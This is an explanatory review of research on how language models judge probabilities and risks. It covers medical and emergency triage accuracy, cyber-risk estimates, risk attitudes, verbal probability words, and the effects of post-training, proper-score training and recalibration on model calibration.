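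The 51.6% comes from four emergency vignettes that described only two patients, each with and without test results, so it is not a general rate of missed emergencies. One patient had a severe asthma attack and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, the tool recommended the emergency department all 128 times.

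In the asthma cases it got wrong, the tool was too reassuring. In one explanation, it identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but discounted the danger, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". In the other half of the vignettes, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the tool also chose the less urgent one 60.8% of the time, and 72.7% of the time when the alternative was the emergency department.

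Missing information explains much of the excess caution in mild cases. Over-triage fell from 95.3% to 34.4% when the vignette included findings such as laboratory results. For a man with a sore throat, the tool recommended seeing a doctor in 13 of 16 answers when given only his symptoms, and in none when also given a negative strep test. This difference is sensible because a negative test lowers the chance of an infection that needs treatment, but the tool may still have been more cautious than the guidelines require.

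The answer format also affects how often models under-triage. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated the test with the same 60 vignettes and six leading models. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt, 21% when they received a natural patient message but had to reply with a letter, and 50% when they answered in free text.

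In all the free-text errors, the models recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which counted as the 24–48 hour level. In 60% of the free-text answers, the models made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. Such advice can be better than an immediate choice when the risk is close to the threshold and one more fact would decide the choice. It can't earn credit in a single-reply test, because the patient never answers.

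Newer models have made fewer errors on other questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three models 150 questions about breathing problems in July 2026. A third of the questions described emergencies. None of the models leaned clearly toward alarm. ChatGPT-5.5's answers were not urgent enough for 4.7% of the questions and too urgent for 5.3%. The figures were 9.3% and 6.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1. Grok had the most uneven split, with 20 answers that were not urgent enough and 11 that were too urgent, but if both errors were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time.

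Another assistant was too reassuring, even though its evaluators had decided in advance to tolerate many more false alarms than misses. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, the assistant's under-triage rate was 6.9% for urgent cases (the limit was 5%) and 18.4% for less urgent cases (the limit was 15%). Its over-triage rate was 11.0%, below the limit of 30%. It recommended self-care in 93 of 772 simulated cases, while the doctors thought self-care was enough in only 59.

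### Real patients and real base rates

Written cases can make a model look much less alarmist than it is in practice, because so many of them are emergencies. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care about 89% of the time, but 25 of the 50 vignettes required immediate emergency care. Emergencies are probably far rarer among people who ask a chatbot about a symptom.

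Suppose a model recognises 95% of emergencies and wrongly raises the alarm in 10% of other cases. On a test where half the cases are emergencies, it labels 52.5% of them emergencies, close to the true share. If only 2% of its users have an emergency, it raises the alarm for 11.7% of them, nearly six times the true share. Whether it raises the alarm too often depends on how harmful missed emergencies are compared with false alarms. About 16% of the people it sends to hospital have an emergency, which is above the 10% threshold in the earlier example.

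The largest test on real patients comes from a university hospital in Thessaloniki. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the records of 39,375 emergency visits and compared their answers with the decisions of the doctors on duty. On average, every model rated the patients as more urgent than the doctors had. Some extra caution is reasonable, though, because the doctors could see the patients, while the models had only the age, the symptoms and any recorded measurements.

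The same models disagreed about who needed a hospital bed. The table below, calculated from their published accuracy, gives the errors of three models.

| Model | Patients the doctors admitted, but the model would not | Patients the doctors did not admit, but the model would |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | about 21% | about 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 25% | about 24% |
| GPT-5 Instant | more than 75% | about 15% |

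Qwen leaned toward admission, Claude was balanced and GPT-5 Instant leaned strongly against admission. GPT-5 Instant overstated urgency relative to the doctors but recommended too few admissions. A general tendency to expect the worst can't explain that combination. The version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering also missed more admissions than it wrongly recommended.

These comparisons measure models against doctors' decisions, not what later happened to the patients. If the doctors admitted people unnecessarily, a model that seems to miss admissions could be right. Agreement between models and people also varies widely. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model in Thessaloniki scored 0.467. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites earlier triage studies with scores from 0.125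 to 0.899.

### Suicide risk

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested when ChatGPT Health displays a banner that offers help and links to a suicide and crisis line. One vignette described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it added normal laboratory results, which don't indicate whether someone will attempt suicide.

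In a wider set of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. Having a method in mind makes the danger greater, so a system biased toward threats should have shown the banner more reliably for those patients.

The banner is an action, so its absence doesn't reveal the model's estimate of the risk of a suicide attempt. The tool advised the man who had thought about pills to see a doctor within 24–48 hours in every answer, with or without the banner, and the physicians considered that acceptable. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not ask clinicians to estimate the risk in these vignettes, so there is no human estimate to compare with the tool's behaviour.

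### Why an inflated disease probability still matters

Sending a patient to hospital can be justified when missing an illness would do more harm than an unnecessary visit, but that doesn't excuse a wrong probability estimate, such as GPT-4's 72% for the smoker with a cough.

The overestimate might make no difference at first. If treatment is worthwhile above 10%, then 72% is high enough, but so is 30%, a figure that the evidence supports. The difference appears after a test. Suppose an X-ray comes back negative, and a negative result is five times as common in patients without pneumonia as in patients with it. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, divides the odds of pneumonia by five:

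- Starting from 30%, the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.086, and the probability falls to about 8%.
- Starting from 72%, the odds fall from 2.57 to 0.51, and the probability falls to about 34%.

The doctor who started from 30% can now stop treatment, while the doctor who started from 72% will continue it, although both interpreted the X-ray correctly. An error in the first estimate can therefore lead to unnecessary treatment even if the model handles the test result well, as GPT-4 did in the earlier screening question.

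### Simulated experts on cyberattacks

Security analysts often lack a base rate, because they want to know about attacks that AI has only recently made possible. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much more damage attackers could do with AI. For each of nine kinds of attack, they calculated

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

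Nine human experts supplied estimates for one of these, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the same estimates while playing five different cybersecurity experts. The simulated experts' probabilities stayed within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%.

Agreement was much weaker for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. The simulated experts' estimates were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%. These differences grow when the estimates are multiplied, so if a model halves each of the three quantities in the formula, the expected damage falls to an eighth. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated experts', in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

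The simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the estimated average when rare disasters account for most of the damage. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 5% chance of costing $100 million. The average is about $6 million, but a forecaster who leaves out the disaster will put it at $1 million. Murray and colleagues think these ranges partly explain why, for two kinds of attack, the simulated experts' figures implied that current AI would reduce the damage. The forecasts of epidemics and prices discussed earlier, by contrast, sometimes had upper ends that were far too high.

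The model was hardly alarmist by the human experts' standard, but its agreement with them doesn't show that its estimates were accurate. There is no base rate to check them against, because nobody has counted how often attackers with a given AI system succeed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the true value, as both GPT-4 and the practitioners were in the pneumonia case.

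The setup may also have made the human and simulated experts' probabilities more similar. Both groups received a baseline figure for attacks without AI and estimated how AI would change it. If they all started from 40% and thought AI would help attackers a little, their answers would be close even if they understood the attack quite differently. Probabilities also can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart they can be, while estimates of the number of attackers have no such limit.

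### Concern about everyday hazards

Psychologists measure attitudes to everyday risks with a questionnaire called DOSPERT, which covers ethics, health and safety, money, recreation and social life. It describes activities such as dangerous sports and asks how risky each seems and how likely the person would be to do it. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the DOSPERT answers of models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 2, with published human results.

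The models rated moral and health risks as far more serious than people did, and gave extremely high ratings even to recreational risks. But when asked what they would do, they were often less cautious than people. This suggests that the high ratings didn't come from a general fear of harm, which should also have led the models to avoid the activities.

Neither answer is a probability, and people's ratings of nuclear power weren't either. The question about behaviour is also odd, because a language model can't go skydiving or drive without a seat belt. It has to simulate a person, and its answer depends on which person it simulates.

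Zhou and colleagues score a model as more rational the higher it rates the risks and the lower its stated willingness to take them. By that standard, a model that rated every activity as extremely dangerous would be perfectly rational. A better standard would compare the ratings with injury rates or financial losses.

Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that models' stated willingness to take risks depends heavily on the kind of risk. In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, they asked 12 models how likely each would be to do 50 things. A score of 20 in a category means the model answered "extremely unlikely" for every item, and 100 means it answered "extremely likely" for every item.

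| Kind of risk | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 20 | 28 |
| Health and safety | 20 | 52 |
| Financial | 36 | 80 |
| Social | 52 | 74 |
| Recreational | 52 | 82 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious model overall, with the minimum score for both ethics and health, and Llama 3.2-3B was the least cautious. The low ethics scores probably have little to do with danger, since the items include cheating on taxes and forging signatures, which a model may reject because they are wrong. Zeng and colleagues did not compare the models with people.

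In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) measured perceived risk separately from decisions. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 100 people steered a simulated drone through wind, assigned urgency levels to invented patients and invested money. In each task they rated the risk from 0 to 100 and made a choice, so the researchers could compare how cautiously each participant acted at the same perceived risk.

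Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. All six fell in a narrow band near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very bold. The models' position near the average is evidence against unusual caution. Their narrower range is to be expected, because six models would usually vary less than 100 people.

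Sun and colleagues did not check whether the risk ratings were accurate. A model that overrated every danger could still look average if it acted on its ratings the way people act on theirs.

The most direct test of models on everyday hazards would be to ask them how many people die each year from tornadoes, diabetes and the other causes in the 1978 study, then compare their answers with official figures. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark includes a task derived from that study, and GPT-4o and several other models showed less bias than people on most of the tasks in that group. But the benchmark measures only how many answers are correct, so it doesn't show which causes of death a model overestimates. A model may also have seen the right answers in training.

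### What "unlikely" means to a model and to a reader

Chatbots often describe risks in words, and readers may take those words to mean different probabilities than the models do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stands for and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but usually gave them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

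Pairs of opposites show the same upward shift. The table adds the average numbers for the two words in each pair.

| Pair | Total for people | Total for models |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 |
| Improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 |
| Very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 |
| Impossible + certain | 98 | 99.9 |

The models assigned probabilities to "unlikely" and "likely" that were about 5 percentage points higher than people's, averaged over the two words. The gap seemed about 2 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" than for positive ones. That difference was barely significant, and it was not significant when the models had to explain their answers.

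A reader who takes these words in the usual human sense will think an event is less likely than the model estimated, whether the event is good or bad. Suppose a model estimates a 25% chance of side effects and calls them "unlikely", and the patient takes this to mean 20%. The patient will be too reassured, and might accept a drug that they would refuse if they knew the risk was 25%. If the model had used the same word for a 25% chance of recovery, the patient would be too pessimistic. The error could even cancel out some of a model's yes-bias.

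This assumes that models choose words the same way they interpret them. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a matching word. In a separate query, they asked what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's second number was on average 4.5 points away from the original. For Llama 3 8B the average gap was 27.7 points, worse than the 25 it would have averaged by always answering 50. Readers may therefore learn very little from a small model's "unlikely".

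The mismatch also occurs when a model reads what people have written. If a geologist writes that an eruption is "unlikely" and means 15%, a model may treat the word as 20% and forecast accordingly. Summaries that keep such words but drop the percentages would make this mistake more common. This would increase yes-bias rather than pessimistic tilt. The effect in real articles may differ, because Petridis and colleagues tested the words without context. Earlier research they cite found that models assign a higher number to the same word when they already treat the statement it describes as true.

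## How post-training shifts the skew, and what corrects it

The best available way to tell whether a skew comes from training text or from post-training is to ask a base model and its post-trained version the same questions. Both share that training text, so a difference between their answers should come from post-training. If the base model already shows the skew, the text is the more likely source.

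Researchers could test the effect of the training text more directly by training several models from scratch, including more bad news in the text for some than for others, and comparing their forecasts. This would be very expensive for large models. Comparing two existing versions of a model costs little, but it is possible only where the developer has released both, which excludes most of the leading commercial models.

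The comparison has weaknesses too. Base models have had little or no training in following instructions, so a strange answer may only mean that the model did not follow the task. A skew that appears only after post-training could also still have a human source, because post-training can bring out something the model learned from text. If developers reward a cautious tone, for example, the model may start to imitate cautious professionals in its training text, including their exaggerated estimates.

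### Eleven pairs of models

Cho and Koshiyama made this comparison for eleven open models on OptimismBench's 60 main scenarios. The score is the sum of a model's probabilities for the good and the bad outcome, minus 100.

| Model | Base score | Post-trained score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
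| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

(Some changes differ by 0.1 from the scores shown because of rounding.)

Cho and Koshiyama found that post-training moved all five Qwen models "toward less optimism" and all four Llama models in the opposite direction. They conclude that post-training sets the direction of a model's bias, and that the direction depends on the model family.

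Because the score measures yes-bias, these shifts don't show whether any model became more optimistic. The separate averages for good and bad outcomes would show that, but Cho and Koshiyama published them only for six commercial models.

The changes in yes-bias are still large. Gemma-2-2b's average answer across good and bad outcomes rose from about 41% to 68%. Post-training also did not make the models more consistent overall. Five of the eleven ended closer to zero bias and six ended further from it, including two of the Qwen models whose bias Cho and Koshiyama say post-training "compresses".

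If human writing taught models to overestimate whatever a question names, base models should lean that way too, but six score above zero and five score below. A small base model's score may not reflect any judgment of probability, though. A model that answered 33 to every question would score −34, almost the same as the base version of Llama-3.2-1B.

The two Llama-3.1 base models gave usable answers only 58% to 63% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11% of the time, so the Mistral comparison means little. Missing answers probably don't explain the rise among the Llama models, because the two Llama-3.2 base models gave usable answers at least 91% of the time and showed an even larger rise.

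Chance is a less likely explanation for the Qwen result than for the Llama one. If each model were equally likely to move up or down, all five Qwen models would move down one time in 32, and all four Llama models would move up one time in 16. These odds assume that the pairs are independent, but models in one family come from the same developer and probably had similar post-training, so the result is closer to one observation per family than to nine independent ones.

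Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the families differ because their developers rewarded different things. They say Qwen's post-training emphasised truthfulness and robustness, while Llama's emphasised helpfulness, which earlier research had linked to overconfident answers. Gemma 2 learned from the answers of a larger conversational model. They did not test this hypothesis. Testing it would require post-training copies of one base model with different rewards and comparing the results.

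Anthropic's models show why such a test is needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a positive score, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones. Size alone can't explain this, because Sonnet scored lowest but is smaller than Opus. Differences in post-training or in training text could explain it, but outsiders can't compare these models with their base versions to find out which.

### Post-training and runaway growth forecasts

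Merrill and colleagues, who found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of accelerating growth, also compared the base and post-trained versions of two Llama 3.1 models. The models had 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Each of the four versions continued 100 series from simulated epidemics, which grew quickly and then declined, and 100 series that grew by steady amounts.

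Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave all four models only a list of numbers to continue. They sampled ten continuations per series and scored them with CRPS, where a higher score means a larger error. The table shows the results for the epidemics at the longest range, 210 steps ahead.

| Model size | Median error, base | Median error, post-trained | Series where post-training made the error at least 10 times larger |
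|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

Larger size and post-training each increased the errors, and together they increased them more than their separate effects would suggest. In the smaller model, post-training barely changed the typical forecast but made many others far worse. In the larger model, it multiplied the median error by about 34. The largest errors must be overestimates, since the number of cases can't fall below zero.

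The problem grew with the length of the forecast. At 16 steps, post-training did not increase the error tenfold for any epidemic. At 90 steps, it did for 27% of epidemics in the smaller model and 51% in the larger one. For the series with steady growth, post-training did not increase the error tenfold in either model at 210 steps.

The numbers again had no labels, so this result is evidence about how the models extrapolate, not about whether they are alarmist. It also suggests that both model size and post-training contribute to the error, since the larger base model did worse than the smaller one and post-training made both worse.

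Post-training includes training on example answers, on people's preferences and on safety. Merrill and colleagues could not tell which step was responsible for the effect because Meta does not release the intermediate versions of Llama. The effect may also be different when a model answers a question with percentiles instead of continuing a bare list of numbers, which people seldom ask an assistant to do.

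### Better answers, worse calibration

Post-training can also make a model too sure of its answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It tested them on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and measured their confidence by the probabilities they gave to the tokens A, B, C and D.

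Post-training raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 71.8%, but it also raised the expected calibration error from 6.2 to 19.3 points. The increase in error ranged from about 2 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama to 32 for the smaller Gemma. Asking the questions in assistants' usual chat format added another 2.7 points.

This experiment can't reveal a general yes-bias, because the probabilities of the four answers can't add up to more than 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran an experiment that can. They presented each answer separately and asked the models to write down how confident they were that it was correct. The average calibration error was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the post-trained models in chat format. Only a quarter of the answers were correct, so underestimates could account for at most 25 of those 61 points. The post-trained models therefore gave high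 probabilities to many wrong answers, which resembles yes-bias.

None of this depends on whether an outcome is good or bad. The effect of post-training can also vary with the task. After post-training, Qwen3-4B's calibration error on the separate answers rose from 45 to 65 points, which suggests that it overestimated more, but in OptimismBench, post-training lowered its probabilities.

One reason for the overconfidence may be the reward used in training. Developers often train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research finding that these reward models score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct. Another possible reason is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026)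 make this point in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* and argue that developers neglect calibration because they seldom measure it. They found no calibration results in the published reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Alur and colleagues' explanation for why forecasts are compressed toward 50%. They think post-training on human preferences probably causes this by making models hedge, but on the knowledge questions post-training made models overconfident. Both could be true, since a model may be overconfident about facts and still too cautious in its forecasts. Alur and colleagues' explanation is still a guess, though, because they did not test a base model.

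None of the comparisons described here measured pessimistic bias before and after post-training. Doing so would require matched good and bad events with known outcomes, and base models that answer the questions reliably.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Post-training can also reduce a skew if the reward depends on what happened. A person who rates a forecast before the outcome is known can only judge whether it sounds sensible, and may prefer a cautious or confident tone. If the question has already resolved, developers can score the forecast probability against the outcome.

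In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, to forecast the outcomes of Polymarket questions. They used 2,113 resolved questions for training and 265 for testing. For each question, the model could search the web and read pages published before a cutoff date, then submitted a probability. It could not see the market's price. The reward was one minus the Brier score. The model made eight attempts at each question, and the training method reinforced whatever had led to the better-rewarded attempts.

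If an event has a true probability *r*, the average reward for a forecast *p* is

1 − *r*(1 − *r*) − (*p* − *r*)²

The model can change only the last term, which is zero when the forecast equals the true probability, so that forecast earns the highest average reward. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Overestimates and underestimates of the same size lower the average reward equally, so the reward favours neither alarm nor reassurance. For an event with a 20% chance, a forecast of 20% earns an average reward of 0.84, and a forecast of 10% or 30% earns 0.83.

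The difference of 0.01 is small compared with the effect of luck, since a forecast of 30% scores 0.51 if the event happens and 0.91 if it doesn't. Training therefore needs many questions to correct a modest skew. A large skew is easier to remove because the penalty grows with the square of the error.

After training, the model's calibration error on the test questions fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The error was calculated from ten groups of 26 or 27 questions, and with groups that small, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of roughly 0.07 by chance, so the real improvement may be proportionally larger than it appears. But the untrained model answered only 79% of the questions and the trained one answered nearly all of them, so the two figures cover somewhat different sets of questions.

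Despite its better calibration, the model forecast slightly worse than always answering 50%. Its average Brier score was 0.254, with unanswered questions counted as 0.25, which was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 in the same test. The questions were hard, because Afifi and colleagues chose only those that the market had priced between 10% and 90%. They did not report signed errors, so the improvement in calibration could have come from removing overestimates, underestimates or both.

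Training on bad events alone shows more clearly what happens to alarming forecasts. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to predict supply-chain shocks, which they defined as unusually large monthly increases in a disruption index. The model read recent news about a country or a product, such as furniture, and gave the probability of a shock the following month. The researchers work for a company that trains forecasting models.

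Their reward was the logarithmic score, which is ln(*p*) if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Like the Brier score, it is proper, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more severely. If an event happens, a 1% forecast receives twice the logarithmic penalty of a 10% forecast (4.6 against 2.3), but only about a 20% larger Brier penalty (0.98 against 0.81).

The table shows the results on 452 later cases, of which 10.4% were shocks.

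| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 0.143 | 0.174 |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 0.130 |
| Always the past rate (14.9%) | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained | 0.079 | 0.053 |

The untrained models did worse than a forecaster who ignored the news and always gave the past rate. Because shocks were rare, most of the models' error probably came from overestimates. Alarm could explain these overestimates, but so could a bias toward answering yes or a tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. Turtel and colleagues could have distinguished alarm from the other two by also asking about unusually large improvements in the index, which are good news.

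The constant forecast's calibration error, calculated from the two rates, is lower than the trained model's. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a forecaster can get a calibration error near zero by always giving the overall rate, even though such forecasts don't distinguish a dangerous month from a quiet one. The trained model did better on the Brier score.

Training also changed the model's written reasoning. Another language model checked the answers and found that the share mentioning a base rate or something similar rose from 9% to 50%. In one example, the untrained model briefly discussed the news and gave a 20% chance of a shock. The trained model first calculated that an increase that large would occur about 16% of the time if monthly changes averaged zero, and about 35% of the time if the latest trend continued, then settled on 30%. Training evidently did not teach it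 to lower every forecast, though one case isn't enough to tell which answer was better calibrated.

Training with a proper score corrects a skew only on questions like those in the training set. If few of the training events happened, a model can increase its reward by lowering all its forecasts, and it may then underestimate the probability of more common events. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) lists calibration under changed conditions as an open problem.

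The reward must also measure the kind of error that needs correcting. A model trained only on yes-or-no questions does not learn how high to set the upper end of a forecast of measles cases. Merrill and colleagues warn that such training may leave the runaway growth forecasts uncorrected or even make them worse. Rewarding percentile forecasts with CRPS would address the problem more directly.

### Warnings and other instructions

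People who can't retrain a model can still change its prompt. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and that it should correct for this. Its average estimate fell by about 3.6 points before rounding, from 49.5 to 46.0. Because the model's bias score had been +10.0, they conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias.

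That comparison doesn't show whether the warning worked as intended. A model that followed it would lower its estimates for good outcomes and raise those for bad ones, so its average over both would hardly change. If the reported average covers both kinds of outcome, the fall suggests that the model lowered its estimates in general. This would reduce yes-bias by more than a third, because lowering both answers by 3.6 points takes about 7 points off the score.

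Such a warning also requires the user to know which way the model errs. Apart from yes-bias, GPT-5.4's averages showed no sign of optimism. If a model isn't optimistic, telling it to be less optimistic could make it pessimistic.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other prompts, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. The table shows how some of the prompts changed the average Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement.

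| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Beware of anchoring on a number | +0.001 |
| Reason in a Bayesian way | +0.030 |
| Propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested, and both made the forecasts worse. The Bayesian prompt moved forecasts further from 50%, from an average distance of 13 points to 20, which would have helped if the models' main problem had been compression. The first two prompts lowered the average forecast by about 2.5 points, the right direction to correct yes-bias, but the improvement could be due to chance. Newer models may respond differently.

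Metaculus instructs its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, which is mainly a remedy for yes-bias. Most forecasting questions ask whether something will change, so the instruction should lower forecasts of both wars and peace deals. When a question asks whether the status quo will continue, such as whether a ceasefire will still hold in June, the instruction should raise the forecast. It can't remove pessimistic tilt, because it applies equally to good and bad changes.

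Changing who appears to have given an answer can have a larger effect. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put an answer in the user's message instead of the model's own, the models' confidence in it fell by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the confidence measure. Calibration improved by 10 to 26 points. A person checking a model's forecast could do the same by pasting it into a new conversation as their own, though the experiment tested knowledge questions, not forecasts.

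### Several estimates, and pairs that must add up

Asking for several estimates may also reduce errors, depending on how they are obtained. Alur and colleagues ran their forecasting system ten times on each question and averaged the results, which improved the Brier score from 0.118 for a single run to 0.114.

Averaging improves the score because it cancels random differences between runs. For any question, the average Brier score of the individual runs equals the Brier score of their average plus the variance between them. The improvement of about 0.004 implies that runs on the same question typically differed from their average by 6 or 7 percentage points. Averaging doesn't remove a skew that all the runs share, so if every run overestimates a danger by about 10 points, the average will too.

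Requesting all the estimates in one answer takes less compute but is less promising. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) asked models for five probabilities and a weight for each. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked directly how likely a keen birdwatcher was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a local birdwatching club. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

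In a later experiment, Jhang asked models for several estimates, either with or without weights. Asking for weights increased the error on problems with a known correct probability by 2.75 points. It also widened the gap between a model's answers to differently framed versions of the same problem by 3.88 points. The results were almost the same whether he used the weights or took a simple average, so the request itself made the answers worse.

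Asking a model for the probability of both an event and its complement makes it possible to correct yes-bias without waiting for outcomes, as in the adjusted OptimismBench averages. If a model gives a ceasefire a 50% chance of holding until spring and a 70% chance of collapsing before then, the two add up to 120%. Subtracting half of the 20-point excess from each gives 40% and 60%, while dividing each by the total gives about 42% and 58%.

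Either method makes the pair add up, but the result may still be wrong. If the ceasefire really has a 50% chance, the model was 10 points too pessimistic, and this error remains after the correction. Jhang found a similar limit with three possible outcomes. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% reduced one measure of error, but the study did not confirm an improvement in accuracy.

### Recalibration

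Recalibration corrects new forecasts with a formula fitted to past ones. A common version, called Platt scaling, uses the logit of a probability, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. The corrected probability *p′* comes from

logit(*p′*) = *a* · logit(*p*) + *b*

A forecaster with enough resolved questions can choose the *a* and *b* that would have given the best scores. Setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 0 leaves every forecast unchanged. The table shows the effect of changing *a* or *b* alone.

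| Original forecast | *a* = 1.73, *b* = 0 | *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0 | *a* = 1, *b* = −0.405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 25% | 7% |
| 25% | 13% | 37% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 87% | 63% | 67% |
| 90% | 98% | 75% | 86% |

An *a* above 1 corrects compression by moving forecasts away from 50%, and an *a* below 1 corrects overconfidence by moving them toward 50%. Neither changes a forecast of exactly 50%. A negative *b* lowers every forecast, and the value in the table divides the odds by 1.5.

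Only *b* can properly remove a yes-bias. Suppose a model gives 60% to success and 60% to failure when each has a 50% chance. Setting *b* to −0.405 lowers both forecasts to 50%. Setting only *a*, to 1.73, raises both to 67% and makes the bias worse. Setting *a* to 0 brings both to 50%, but it also makes every other forecast the same, which removes all the information in them.

Alur and colleagues set *a* to √3, or about 1.73, a value proposed in earlier research on combining forecasts, and left out *b*. This improved the Brier score of their ten-run averages from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the formula to other questions in the same benchmark improved the score to 0.1071, but fitting it to an older set of questions improved it only to 0.1104, about half as much. A correction can therefore lose much of its value when the questions change.

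The human forecasts in the benchmark needed almost the same correction, with the superforecasters' combined forecasts scoring best at *a* = 1.72. Compression in such averages is therefore not unique to language models and doesn't require post-training. Averaging can itself cause it, because forecasters who each have different evidence may all be less certain than someone who had all of it. An adjustment of √3 also isn't right for every system, since it made the GPT-5.1 forecasts in Yuan and colleagues' study slightly worse.

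Correcting a pessimistic tilt requires different adjustments for good and bad events. In the earlier example, the model assigns a 25% probability to bad events and 5% to good ones, though both happen 10% of the time. The table shows two corrections, with *a* kept at 1.

| Correction | Bad events | Good events | Yes-bias | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 5 | 10 |
| One *b* for all events (−0.49) | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0 | 6.9 |
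| Separate *b* for bad (−1.10) and good (+0.75) | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The single *b* brings the average signed error over all events to zero. But the model still overestimates bad events by about 7 points, and its forecasts for good events are now further below 10% than before. Checking only the overall average would miss both errors, which the separate values remove.

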